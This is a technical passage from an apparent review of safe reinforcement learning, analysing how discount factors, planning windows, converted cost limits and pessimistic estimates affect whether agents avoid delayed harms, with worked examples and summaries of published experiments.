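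The targets are also estimates, because the Bellman update computes each one from the critic's own output at the next state. Information about a harm therefore moves back one step per update. If the harm is 40 steps ahead, that information has to pass through 40 such estimates, and the error in any of them may be larger than the harm's discounted cost.

A limit of zero is rarely practical with a learned critic because of prediction errors, which led Huang and colleagues to set their limit above zero. Suppose a critic's error can be as large as 0.02 in either direction. The designer then has to set the limit to at least 0.02 to avoid rejecting safe actions whose true discounted cost is 0. With that limit, the critic is sure to detect a harm only if the harm's true discounted cost exceeds 0.04. A harm that is certain to occur meets this condition up to 30 steps ahead at γ = 0.9, which is not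 far enough for a 40-step failure delay, and up to 320 steps ahead at γ = 0.99.

This calculation assumes that the critic's error is the same at every discount factor. A critic with γ = 0.99 has to predict events much further ahead and may be less accurate, which would make the advantage of the higher factor smaller than calculated. However, the error would have to grow more than fifteenfold before the detection range at γ = 0.99 fell to 40 steps.

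Two measures can make the small signals easier to learn. Before the agent acts, Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on recorded data that include violations. Honari and colleagues store unsafe transitions in a separate memory and use the larger of two critics' estimates. Both measures make the network less likely to underestimate harm, but the value it is trained to predict is still discounted.

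Yun and colleagues avoid the difficulty by checking safety through simulation rather than a learned value. They write that values learned by neural networks are not provably reliable in general. At each step, their controller uses a known model of the system to simulate the backup policy from the current state, and it allows only actions that keep a safe return to the base set available. In their quadrotor experiment, all episodes were safe with this restriction, and none were safe when they removed it after training.

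This method also has a planning window because its simulation covers a fixed period. It ignores any return to safety that would take longer than the window, which makes the controller too cautious in some states. A planner without a critic is instead not cautious enough.

### A goal the agent never reaches

Discounting can also make an agent fail at its task without causing an accident. In the example by Georgiev and colleagues from the previous section, which involves no penalty or limit, an agent with γ = 0.9 pushes against a wall forever instead of walking five steps to its goal.

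The proof shows that the agent never reaches the goal if repeating a loop forever has a lower discounted cost than the lowest-cost route to the goal. If one round of the loop takes N steps and has a discounted cost of c, repeating it forever costs c/(1 − γ^N). For the wall, N and c are both 1.

The safe-arrival value avoids this problem. Pushing against the wall forever would have a value of 0, because the agent never arrives, while walking to the goal would have a value of β^5, so the agent walks for any β above zero. The agent in the wall example goes wrong because it adds up discounted running costs and gives no separate weight to reaching the goal.

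This failure differs from the car's in two ways that matter for safety. First, the agent at the wall can still recover, because after a thousand wasted steps the goal is as close as it was at the start and a higher γ would still get the agent there. No discount factor can help a car at full speed 30 metres from the strip. Second, the mistake shows in the recorded costs from the first step, because each push against the wall incurs a cost of 1. The car's cost stays at 0 until it enters the strip, so anyone who watches only the recorded costs will notice the mistake too late to correct it.

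Failing to reach a goal can become a safety failure if waiting uses up a resource the agent needs. For example, a drone may hover because each second of hovering is penalized less than a second of flying home. At first it has only failed to reach its goal, but once its battery no longer holds enough charge for the flight, it is in an irrecoverable state.

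## What happens to a discounted cost limit over a long episode?

In the examples so far, the harm happens once, as when a car hits a pedestrian. In many other tasks, the agent can do a small harm repeatedly, and the designer limits how often. A typical limit for simulated robots is 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The estimate from a critic that discounts future costs can't be compared directly with this limit, so the designer first has to work out which discounted limit corresponds to 25.

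### Converting the limit

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give a formula for this. Suppose the designer permits unsafe steps at a certain rate over an episode of N steps. If costs arrive evenly, the expected cost at every step equals the rate, so the discounted total is

d = rate × (1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)) = rate × (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

Allowing 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 means a rate of 0.025, which gives a discounted limit of about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues allow unsafe actions in 10% of steps, which gives a limit of 10.

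The discounted cost limit is approximately rate/(1 − γ) when γ^N is close to zero, where rate is the allowed fraction of unsafe steps and N is the number of steps in the episode. This approximation works at γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, where γ^N is 0.00004. At γ = 0.999 and the same N, γ^N is 0.37, and the approximation would convert an allowance of 25 unsafe steps into a discounted limit of 25 instead of 15.8.

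The formula fails when costs do not arrive evenly. Suppose a policy causes no harm for 500 steps and then violates the safety requirement at every one of the last 500. It has 20 times the permitted number of violations, but its discounted total from the start of the episode is

(0.99^500 − 0.99^1000)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.65

The policy's discounted cost is about a quarter of the limit, so it passes easily. The opposite error occurs when violations come at the start of the episode. A policy that commits a violation in each of the first three steps and none afterwards has a discounted cost of 2.97 and fails, although it has used only 3 of its 25 permitted violations.

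The table shows how much the number of permitted violations depends on when they occur. Each row converts the same limit of 25 violations in 1,000 steps.

| γ | Converted limit | Most violations permitted at the start | Most violations permitted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.50 | 2 | 633 |
| 0.995 | 4.97 | 5 | 310 |
| 0.999 | 15.81 | 15 | 42 |

At γ = 0.995, the converted limit rejects the policy with 500 late violations, which has a discounted cost of 15.0, but it would still allow a policy with 310 late violations.

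Whether an agent has a reason to save its violations for the end depends on how the discount factors for reward and cost compare. Suppose every violation earns the same extra reward. If the two factors are equal, a violation earns the same discounted reward per unit of the cost limit it uses at any time, so the agent has no reason to prefer early or late violations. If the cost factor is lower than the reward factor, later violations earn more discounted reward per unit of the limit, and the best policy postpones them. If the cost factor is higher, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe as common practice, earlier violations earn more per unit.

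The conversion also gives odd results for a harm that ends the episode. A designer who accepts a 10% chance of one crash in 1,000 steps is accepting an average rate of 0.0001 crashes per step, which converts to a limit of 0.01 at γ = 0.99. This limit allows at most about a 1.1% chance of a crash at step 10, which is much stricter than intended, but it still allows a crash that is certain to happen at step 459 or later. An unconverted limit of 0.1 would allow a certain crash from step 230 onwards, so the conversion makes the limit rule out certain crashes for longer, but not for the whole episode.

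### How the remaining limit grows

An agent that has to keep to a limit over a whole episode needs to know how much of it is left. For a discounted limit, the rule follows from the definition. Let z be the remaining limit at the current step and c the cost of that step. The agent stays within the limit if

c + γ × (discounted cost from the next step on) ≤ z

Subtracting c and dividing by γ gives the limit on everything from the next step on:

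z' = (z − c)/γ

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, build a method on this rule. They start z at d and add it to the state, so the policy can take more risk when more of the limit remains. If z falls below zero, the agent receives a large fixed penalty at each step in place of its normal reward. They want the limit to hold in every episode, not merely on average, and give landing a plane as an example where an average is not good enough.

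Each step subtracts the cost incurred from the remaining limit and divides the remainder by γ, which makes it grow. At γ = 0.99, each step without cost raises the remaining limit by about 1%, and the growth compounds. The next table starts from the converted limit of 2.5 in a 1,000-step episode.

| Steps without cost | Growth of the limit | Remaining limit | Violations in a row it now permits |
|---|---|---|---|
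| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.7-fold | 6.8 | 7 |
| 200 | 7.5-fold | 18.7 | 20 |
| 300 | 20-fold | 51 | 70 |
| 500 | 152-fold | 380 | All 500 that remain |

Even if the agent takes an unsafe step every time, forever, its total discounted cost is only 100. After 367 steps without cost, the remaining limit is about 100, so nothing the agent does from then on can break it. The 633 in the first table is the number of steps left in the episode at that point.

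The rule is correct because it restates, at a later step, what the discounted limit allowed from the start. A designer who dislikes the numbers in the table should object to the discount rather than the rule.

Sootla and colleagues avoid the growth in their experiments by setting the cost discount factor to 1, so that z' = z − c. They also divide z by the original limit and write that the result always lies between 0 and 1. This is true with a factor of 1 as long as the agent keeps to the limit, but at γ = 0.99, 100 steps without cost would raise the value to 2.7.

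The results support tracking the remaining limit but do not test the version in which that limit grows. On a pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms that tracked the remaining limit stayed within the limit in every test episode, while versions that limited only the average cost exceeded it in some. On a more complex robot navigation task, a few episodes exceeded the limit even with tracking.

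Sootla and colleagues also removed z from the state but kept the penalty. On a double pendulum, the agent then incurred much less safety cost than the limit allowed and did its task considerably worse, apparently because it could not tell how much of the limit remained. The change mattered little on the single pendulum because the test episodes all started from nearly the same position. The remaining limit was therefore about the same at a given step in every episode, and observing it helped the agent little.

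### Applying the same limit in every state

The alternative is to ignore past costs and apply the original limit afresh in every state. Ma and colleagues do this in Feasible Actor-Critic. Their definition requires the critic's estimate to be at most d from every starting state where some policy can achieve this. During training, the algorithm applies the same d to states sampled from past experience, so in practice the limit also covers states from the middle of episodes.

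This detects the policy that delays its violations until the second half of the episode. At step 500, its discounted future cost is 99.3, about forty times the limit of 2.5.

A fresh limit can even restore a bound on the undiscounted total, as a short derivation shows. An exact critic satisfies V(s_t) = c_t + γV(s_(t+1)) on average, so the expected cost of each step is the expected value of V(s_t) − γV(s_(t+1)). Adding this up over N steps gives

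total cost = V(s_0) + (1 − γ)·[V(s_1) + … + V(s_(N−1))] − γV(s_N)

where each V stands for its average. If V is at most d in every state the agent visits, the total is at most

d × [1 + (N − 1)(1 − γ)]

With a discounted limit of d = 2.5, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and an episode of N = 1,000 steps, requiring the limit to hold from every step onward permits at most about 27.5 violations, close to the 25 the designer wanted. Checking the same limit only at the start permits up to 633.

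When the limit applies afresh at every step, the agent can no longer choose when to use its allowance. Three violations in a row break the converted limit of 2.5 at any point in the episode, even if there were none before. A policy that violates exactly once every 40 steps, 25 times in total, also fails, because its discounted cost counted from an early violation is about 3.0. The limit fits only a policy whose risk is the same at every step.

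Experiments by Ma and colleagues are consistent with the derivation. They compared their algorithm, Feasible Actor-Critic, with three algorithms that limit the average cost over starting states, on two navigation tasks with a permitted rate of 10%. In the first task, 3 of 100 test episodes with Feasible Actor-Critic exceeded that rate, compared with 52 to 73 for the other algorithms. In the second task, 8 of 100 exceeded it, compared with 47 to 77 for the others.

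This is only partial evidence about fresh limits, because Feasible Actor-Critic also learns a separate penalty weight for each state and builds on a different base algorithm. It earned less reward than the others in both tasks, so some of its safety may come from greater caution.

The derivation also requires V to be the cost of what the agent will actually do. A planner that simulates a sequence of actions and checks its cost may not meet this condition, because it may abandon that sequence one step later.

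### Plans the agent never carries out

The planner carries out only the first action before it plans again, so the rest of the plan is in effect a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. That prediction can be wrong even if the agent's model of its surroundings is perfect.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which this goes as badly as possible. At each step the agent can collect a reward or wait. It can collect only once, and the reward rises with each step it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one and ignores later steps, so its window is H = 2.

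At the first step, collecting immediately earns 1/2. Waiting one step and then collecting earns 2/3, so the agent waits. At the second step it could collect 2/3 as planned, but the window now includes the third step, where the reward is 3/4, so it waits again. It makes the same choice at every later step and never collects anything.

An agent with ordinary discounting does better. If it plans over an infinite future with γ = 0.9, then from the starting point, collecting at step 1, 2, 3 or 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 or 0.583 respectively, and collecting later is worth less. The agent therefore plans to collect at the third step, and it does so because collecting is still the best choice when that step arrives.

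Lattimore and Hutter call an agent's discounting time consistent if its earlier and current discount weights always lead to the same action in every environment. They prove that this holds exactly when the weights the agent uses at any later time are a constant multiple of the weights it gave to the same time steps at the start.

Weights of γ^t pass the test because the next step counts 1/γ times as much as the one after it, whenever the agent compares them. A moving window fails because step 3 has a weight of 0 when the agent is at step 1 and full weight when it is at step 2, but a window that ends at a fixed date passes. If the weights depend only on the delay, γ^t is the only pattern that passes, which the economist Robert Strotz had already proved in a different setting.

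By this test, a planner with no critic is inconsistent even if it discounts within its window. A planner that applies γ^H to an undiscounted critic is also inconsistent, because the relative weight of two later dates changes as the window reaches them. If the planner and critic both discount by γ, the weights are consistent, but those on late hazards can still be too small.

Lattimore and Hutter do not claim that moving windows usually cause trouble. Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, and serious inconsistency seems rare among them, presumably because few games reward endless waiting. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small departures from consistency, such as those caused by rounding errors, can make the agent only slightly worse off. How much moving windows matter for safety depends on whether realistic hazards resemble their example.

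### A repair that is always postponed

Maintenance might be one such case. Suppose a controller runs a pump with a worn seal. The seal will burst at step 100 and flood the site unless the controller services it first. A service takes five steps, so it has to begin by step 95. Each step the controller waits makes servicing slightly less disruptive to production, so the reward for starting the service rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, as in the example above.

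With a two-step window and no critic, the controller always plans to service the pump at the next step and never does. At step 95 it still postpones the service because the burst is outside its window. The burst enters the window at step 99, when a service would take too long.

A longer window solves the problem in this case. A six-step window at step 95 includes step 100, so the controller predicts the flood and starts the service just in time. It still postpones the service as long as it can, but the delay no longer causes harm. Requiring every plan to end in a known safe state, a method discussed later, could also prevent the flood.

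In another version of the example, the seal leaks instead of bursting, with a cost of 1 at every step until the controller repairs it. A repair takes one step, which yields no reward. The controller uses γ = 0.99 and applies the converted limit of 2.5 again at every step.

A plan to leak for two more steps and then repair the seal has a discounted cost of 1.99, which is within the limit of 2.5. Leaking for three steps would raise the discounted cost to 2.97 and exceed the limit. The repair loses a step of production, and because the controller discounts rewards, it chooses to repair as late as the limit allows, after two leaking steps. It carries out the first leaking step and then plans again with the limit reset to 2.5. The same plan is allowed again, so the repair stays two steps away. The seal leaks for the whole episode, although every plan the controller chose was within the limit.

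The inconsistency comes from resetting the limit. Even an infinite window would give the plan the same score, because the plan includes the repair and its predicted cost after the repair is zero. The weights are also consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's test, which deals with agents that maximise a discounted sum.

How much the seal leaks depends on how the controller keeps track of the limit and on when the leak begins:

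| How the controller applies the limit | Leak begins at step 0 | Leak begins at step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh limit of 2.5 on each new plan | 1,000 leaking steps | 500 |
| Fresh limit of 2.5 on its real behaviour | 2 | 2 |
| Remaining discounted limit, starting at 2.5 | 2 | 500 |
| Remaining undiscounted limit, starting at 25 | 25 | 25 |

In the third row, a leak at the start reduces the remaining limit from 2.5 to 1.52 and then to 0.52, which is too little for a third leaking step, so the controller has to repair the seal. If the leak starts after 500 steps without cost, the limit has grown to 380 and the controller never has to repair the seal. Only the last row matches the designer's limit of 25 in both columns.

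The second row needs a critic that predicts the cost of the controller's actual behaviour. If the controller keeps postponing the repair, this critic learns that the future cost is close to 100, and the controller fails the check. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues train a critic that predicts the lowest cost any policy could still achieve. If a designer used such a critic with a fresh limit, it would not detect the problem, because a repair is always still possible and the lowest achievable cost therefore stays low however often the controller postpones the repair.

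### Counting past costs in full

The last row of the table assumes that the controller can predict undiscounted future cost, but critics are easier to train with a discount. An obvious compromise is to count past costs in full and discount only future ones. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) do this in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* with an agent called UCP. The agent receives a running total of the cost, and its constraint penalises only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the limit.

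They give two reasons for leaving the running total undiscounted. First, the benchmark measures undiscounted cost, so the agent can tell from an undiscounted total how much of the limit it actually has left. Second, dividing by γ at every step keeps widening the range of totals the agent has to learn to handle.

A comparison variant uses the discounted rule for the running total. The table shows the average cost per episode on some of the simulated robot tasks, with a nominal limit of 25. HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid are walking or running robots with a speed limit, and the other two tasks involve moving around hazards.

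| Task | γ | Cost, past undiscounted | Cost, past discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 25.3 | 129.7 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 21.7 | 253.2 |
| Walker2d | 0.99 | 25.6 | 273.5 |
| Humanoid | 0.99 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.999 | 11.0 | 18.9 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.999 | 14.6 | 83.6 |

The discounted variant exceeded 25 in five of the six speed-limit tasks. Among the sixteen navigation tasks, it exceeded 25 only in the four "Circle" tasks. The differences are large, but each figure comes from only five training runs, and some vary widely between runs.

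The conversion formula may explain the results on the speed-limit tasks. If the variant used 25 directly as a discounted limit, as the description of the method implies, then at γ = 0.99 it was allowed 250 evenly spread violations in 1,000 steps, and more if they came late. The variant may have roughly kept to this limit, which was about ten times looser than the benchmark's. If so, the comparison shows the danger of mixing discounted and undiscounted limits more than any weakness of the discounted rule.

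This explanation does not work for the Circle tasks. At γ = 0.999, a discounted limit of 25 permits at most about 65 violations in a 1,000-step episode, even if they all come at the end, and fewer in a shorter episode. The variant's average cost was between 84 and 90. Something else must have gone wrong, possibly the difficulty Moghimi and Ávila Pires describe in learning from a wide range of running totals.

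In the speed-limit tasks, the trained robots tended to run too fast early on, use up the limit and then slow down. This fits the incentive described above. With an undiscounted running total, a violation uses up the same amount of the limit whenever it happens, but the reward it brings is worth more if it comes early.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires have no theory yet for their compromise and leave open whether there is a principled reason for it. It can fail the test for time consistency by making an agent drop a plan it had accepted. For example, with γ = 0.99 and an undiscounted limit of 25, a plan to violate at each of the last 500 steps has a discounted cost of 0.65 at the start of the episode, so it meets the limit. The discounted cost rises as the violations come closer, but the remaining limit stays at 25 instead of growing with it. At step 363, 137 steps before the first violation, the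 discounted cost exceeds 25 and the agent has to drop the plan.

Here the change of mind makes the agent safer, provided it can still avoid the violations at step 363.

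## What have experiments that vary the window, the discount or the penalty found?

The calculations so far assume exact estimates of future cost, but trained agents' estimates are inexact, so only experiments can show how much the planning window, the discount and the penalty matter in practice. Few experiments vary any of the three, and most that do also change something else.

### Penalties and short windows on simulated robots

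Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty method on four simulated robots (Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid) that earned reward for moving forward. An episode ended in a safety violation if the robot fell or, for Cheetah, if its head touched the ground. The standard Hopper, Ant and Humanoid tasks also give a bonus for every step the robot stays up. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus so that the reward did not already favour safety.

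The experiments used γ = 0.99 throughout and trained each algorithm five times. The model-based method earned at least as much reward as four model-free safe learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. The other methods had no model of the robot, so that comparison mixes several differences. A cleaner comparison is with the same algorithm at C = 0, which learned about as quickly but had more violations.

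They also fixed the penalty C by hand at several values. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower learning of the task, though they show this only as curves. The direction agrees with Lemma 3.1, but the result is weak evidence about discounting. A robot that has lost its balance presumably falls within a few dozen steps, and at γ = 0.99 a harm 30 steps away still has 74% of its weight. The sweep mostly shows the effect of weighting harm more heavily relative to reward, and that effect would be much the same without a discount. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a similar trade-off with a penalty for model uncertainty: the agent broke the constraint when the penalty was low and often failed to learn the task when it was high.

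A bigger penalty does not reliably make training safe. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), agents with no penalty violated their constraints 82.8% of the time during training. The three penalties tried reduced this only to 78.0%, 74.5% and 67.0%. An agent has to learn from a penalty, but a filter corrects dangerous actions from the first step, before the agent carries them out. Adding a filter cut the violation rate to about 0.2%, whatever the penalty.

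Thomas and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 10 steps and found that 10 worked slightly better, though they give no figures for the difference. Their agent uses the model to generate short imagined runs, then trains a critic and a policy on those runs and real experience, rather than choosing actions by searching over the window. The critic's estimate covers whatever comes after the last imagined step, which a planner without a critic would ignore. The slight difference is therefore not evidence that hazards beyond the window hardly matter.

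### A shield that looks further ahead

The best evidence on window length comes from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026). A shield is a program that blocks risky actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. For each action, the paper's shield calculates the lowest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps, and blocks the action if that chance is above 5%. If every action is above 5%, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest. It gives all h steps full weight and ignores later steps, so changing h changes the window without changing any discount.

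The shield is given the possible transitions but estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. By default, it uses the worst probabilities in the estimated range. Brorholt and colleagues trained agents in five small environments, 100 times for each setting. They calculated the final policy's undiscounted probability of an unsafe episode exactly instead of counting accidents.

In the aircraft task, the agent has to keep its distance from another plane. It has to walk around a predator in antlion and around holes in sinkholes. In crossroads, the agent picks one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps; one road is safe, and the other gives more reward but is dangerous. In gravity, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. For each task, the table lists the chance of an unsafe episode (the risk, in per cent) and the average reward at each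 lookahead h.

| Task and measure | h = 6 | 12 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 150 | 175 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, risk | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Aircraft, reward | 14.50 | 14.78 | 14.89 | 14.89 | 14.89 | 14.89 | 14.89 | 14.89 | 14.89 | 14.89 |
| Antlion, risk | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Antlion, reward | 6.42 | 5.90 | 5.71 | 4.67 | 4.39 | 5.27 | 5.37 | 5.14 | 5.42 | 5.33 |
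| Sinkholes, risk | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Sinkholes, reward | 48.50 | 54.81 | 56.31 | 57.12 | 56.35 | 57.05 | 57.09 | 57.07 | 57.19 | 57.18 |
| Crossroads, risk | 40.1 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Crossroads, reward | 9.57 | 9.57 | 9.57 | 9.57 | 9.57 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| Gravity, risk | 47.1 | 33.3 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
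| Gravity, reward | 24.61 | 23.16 | 22.16 | 19.36 | 13.55 | 8.27 | 5.21 | 3.81 | 2.90 | 1.24 |

A longer lookahead, h, did not always reduce the risk. In gravity, the risk fell with every increase in h. In antlion, it rose until h = 50 and then fell back to its starting level, which Brorholt and colleagues do not explain. In sinkholes, it barely changed. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so a lookahead longer than that adds nothing. The aircraft shield also used its fallback rule most of the time, which helps explain how the risk could stay above 5%.

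Crossroads is the clearest example of a hazard beyond the window. Increasing the lookahead from 6 steps to 75 had no effect, but at 100 steps the agent switched to the safe road. A designer who had tested only 6, 25 and 75 steps would have concluded that the lookahead made no difference.

Brorholt and colleagues write that the dangerous road in the crossroads task carries a risk at each step, but their results do not fit an even risk. A total of 40.1% over 100 steps would then mean about 0.5% per step, and the chance of harm within a 12-step lookahead would already be 6%, enough for the shield to block the road. The table makes more sense if most of the danger lies more than 75 steps from the choice.

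On that reading, ignoring harm more than 75 steps ahead was worse than a mild discount would have been. Suppose all the harm comes at step 100. An exact critic with γ = 0.99 would give the dangerous road a score of 0.401 × 0.99^100, or 0.147, and a limit of 0.05 would rule it out. With γ = 0.9, the score would be about 0.00001, well below the limit.

The agents' own learning algorithm did use γ = 0.9. Without a shield, and despite a strong penalty for unsafe states, they took the dangerous road and had the same 40.1% risk. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that the more frequent positive rewards outweighed the bad outcomes. Discounting may also have contributed, because a penalty more than 75 steps away keeps less than 0.04% of its weight. Whether it did depends on when the rewards arrive, since a reward at the end of the road would shrink just as much. Training the same agents with γ = 0.99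 would help to test this, but Brorholt and colleagues report no such run.

Safety in gravity came with a large drop in reward, from 24.61 to 1.24. Much of that loss probably comes from uncertainty in the model rather than the lookahead itself. At the default lookahead of 100 steps, a shield using the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 with a 4.5% risk, while one using estimated probabilities allowed 8.27 with a 4.0% risk. Assuming the worst at each of 100 steps makes nearly everything near the well look dangerous.

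### Predicting a fall half a second ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) varied the window H of a critic that predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a failure such as a fall. A safety layer adjusts the robot's action when the prediction worsens. They trained the robot on flat ground, then pushed it harder than in training, on flat and uneven ground.

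A window of 25 steps (half a second) gave the best compromise. A window of 50 steps tended to do worse, especially as the disturbances grew. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning longer predictions, which made the critic overcautious in unfamiliar conditions. The safety layer then intervened too often, which reduced reward and could lead to more failures. They show these results as curves, without numbers in the text, and their list of settings gives a window of 5 steps, not the 25 they recommend.

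Ju and colleagues also apply a discount when they train the critic. They multiply the weight of an unsafe example by 0.95 for every step until the failure, because they regard distant failures as less reliable evidence. A failure 25 steps away therefore has a weight of 0.28, and one 50 steps away has 0.08. Unlike discounting a cost, this doesn't change the correct prediction for a state that always leads to a fall. If only some runs from a state end in a fall, the low weight pulls the prediction towards "safe", although the researchers also oversample unsafe examples, which pulls it the other way. So the 50-step critic had a harder prediction to learn, and the extra steps had little weight in its training. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

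The same paper offers some evidence that earlier warnings help. Ju and colleagues compared their critic with one trained in the style of SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, with only the last 100 milliseconds of a run labelled unsafe. On flat ground, their critic gave warning an average of 30 steps before a failure, compared with 12 for the other, and missed 8% of unsafe episodes instead of 17%. When each critic drove the same kind of safety layer, the robot with the earlier warning coped better with pushes, but random noise in the actions affected both robots about equally. The comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting further ahead, because the critics also differ in training loss and only one combines several networks into a cautious estimate.

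### Changing the discount factor

A short literature search found no experiment that changes only the cost discount factor. One may well exist.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a safety filter with a discount factor separate from the one for task reward, and tried values of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. With ten training runs per value, the choice of discount factor had no significant effect on violations or reward.

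There is a simple reason to expect this. The filter earns 1 for every step the system stays in states that are safe and that the model predicts well. On leaving them it receives a penalty of 1/(1−γ), and the run ends. If that happens after T steps, the discounted total is

(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) − γ^T/(1 − γ) = (1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ)

For any γ between 0 and 1, this total rises as T rises, so postponing failure always gives a better score. When outcomes are predictable, the discount changes the size of the score but not which action scores highest. The filter's score doesn't include task reward, and only a small term that discourages unnecessary interference competes with safety. If an agent instead weighs harm against reward, or compares it with a fixed limit, the discount can change which action it chooses.

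The test is also limited because it changes two things at once, the discount factor and the penalty, which goes from 50 to 100 to 200. The range of discount factors is narrow for a task in which failures come quickly. If a bad action on CartPole leads to failure 20 steps later, the weight of that failure goes only from 0.67 at γ = 0.98 to 0.90 at γ = 0.995.

Other researchers could have varied the cost discount but apparently had little reason to. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) gives its safety critic a separate discount factor to limit how far back the failure signal travels. *MESA* (2021) also has a separate factor. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) leaves the factor at "the usual default value 0.99" and varies the safety threshold. As expected, stricter thresholds reduce failures and slow learning. The tuning runs in *LS3*, described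 earlier, changed the discount and the threshold together, so they can't show the effect of either one alone.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The missing experiment needs a task in which the designer can set the failure delay exactly, and a version of crossroads would do. At the first step, the agent chooses between a safe road and a road that gives an immediate bonus but leads to harm k steps later with probability 0.5. The agent can't turn back, and the harm ends the episode. Neither road gives any later reward, because the prospect of losing it would deter the agent even without a safety cost.

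The agent must keep its expected discounted cost at or below 0.1, and only γ and k vary. The next table gives the dangerous road's score, 0.5 × γ^k, and what an agent with exact estimates would choose.

| γ | k = 10 | k = 40 | k = 100 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.174, refuses | 0.007, accepts | 0.00001, accepts | under 0.00001, accepts |
| 0.97 | 0.369, refuses | 0.148, refuses | 0.024, accepts | 0.001, accepts |
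| 0.99 | 0.452, refuses | 0.334, refuses | 0.183, refuses | 0.067, accepts |
| 0.995 | 0.476, refuses | 0.409, refuses | 0.303, refuses | 0.183, refuses |
| 1 | 0.5, refuses | 0.5, refuses | 0.5, refuses | 0.5, refuses |

The relevant score is the undiscounted share of episodes that end in harm, which should be 50% wherever the agent accepts the road and 0% elsewhere.

An experiment that varies the window, the safety discount or the penalty should keep the reward discount fixed and give the agent the true model, because model error can itself cause violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), safety violations accumulated during training when a biased model was combined with a cost that appears only at the violation.

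If the agent can do harm repeatedly, a fixed discounted limit allows more harm when γ is lower. By Ma and colleagues' conversion formula, a limit of 2.5 allows unsafe actions in 25% of steps at γ = 0.9 but in only 1.25% at γ = 0.995. An experiment that lowered γ without changing the limit would therefore produce more violations even if every harm were immediate. This problem doesn't arise when the first harm ends the episode.

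With exact estimates, the outcome can be calculated in advance, so running the experiment would only check the code. Replacing the exact critic with a trained network would make the experiment informative. As noted earlier, a critic with a high discount factor may be less accurate, and nobody seems to have measured whether the extra error is large enough to cancel the benefit of the higher discount factor. If it is, some of the agents in the bottom rows would accept the dangerous road or refuse the safe one because of false alarms. Each trained agent will probably end up either always or never taking the road, so five runs per cell would be too few. The 100 repetitions that Brorholt and colleagues used would be about right.

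A control condition would add an exit from the dangerous road one step before the harm. The agent could then take the road, collect the bonus and leave in time, since by then the score of staying on is at least 0.45 at every γ in the table. Discounting alone should therefore cause no harm. If the agents still failed to leave, errors in the critic would be the likely cause.

Brorholt and colleagues have published their code, which already includes crossroads. The main change would be to replace the shield's cut-off after h steps with a discount.

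## Do pessimistic cost estimates correct the error?

A common remedy for unreliable safety estimates is to use a pessimistic cost estimate, which takes the upper end of the range the data allow. An action with poorly understood consequences then gets a higher cost than the agent's best guess.

Pessimism does not reliably correct the error from discounting. Discounting lowers the estimate of a late harm by a factor that depends on γ and the delay before the harm. Pessimism raises the estimate by a margin that depends on how much the agent knows about its surroundings. This margin shrinks as the agent gathers data, but the reduction from discounting stays the same.

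### A bonus for unfamiliar actions

The construction is easiest to follow in a tabular problem, where states and actions are few enough to count. DOPE, an algorithm that Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) present in a paper of the same name, counts how often it has tried each action in each state at each time step. From these counts it estimates the average cost ĉ and the probabilities of the next states. Standard statistical inequalities then supply two error margins, β_cost for the cost and β_model for the transition probabilities, added up over all possible next states. The pessimistic cost of one step is

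ĉ + β_cost + N·β_model

where N is the number of steps in an episode. The factor N is there because a wrong transition probability can send the agent to a state with a different future cost, and when each step costs at most 1, two futures can differ by at most N.

The algorithm then looks for a policy that stays within the limit under these inflated costs. With high probability the real costs are lower, so the policy stays within the limit in reality too. Bura and colleagues prove that this holds for every episode of learning if the designer supplies a baseline policy already known to be safe.

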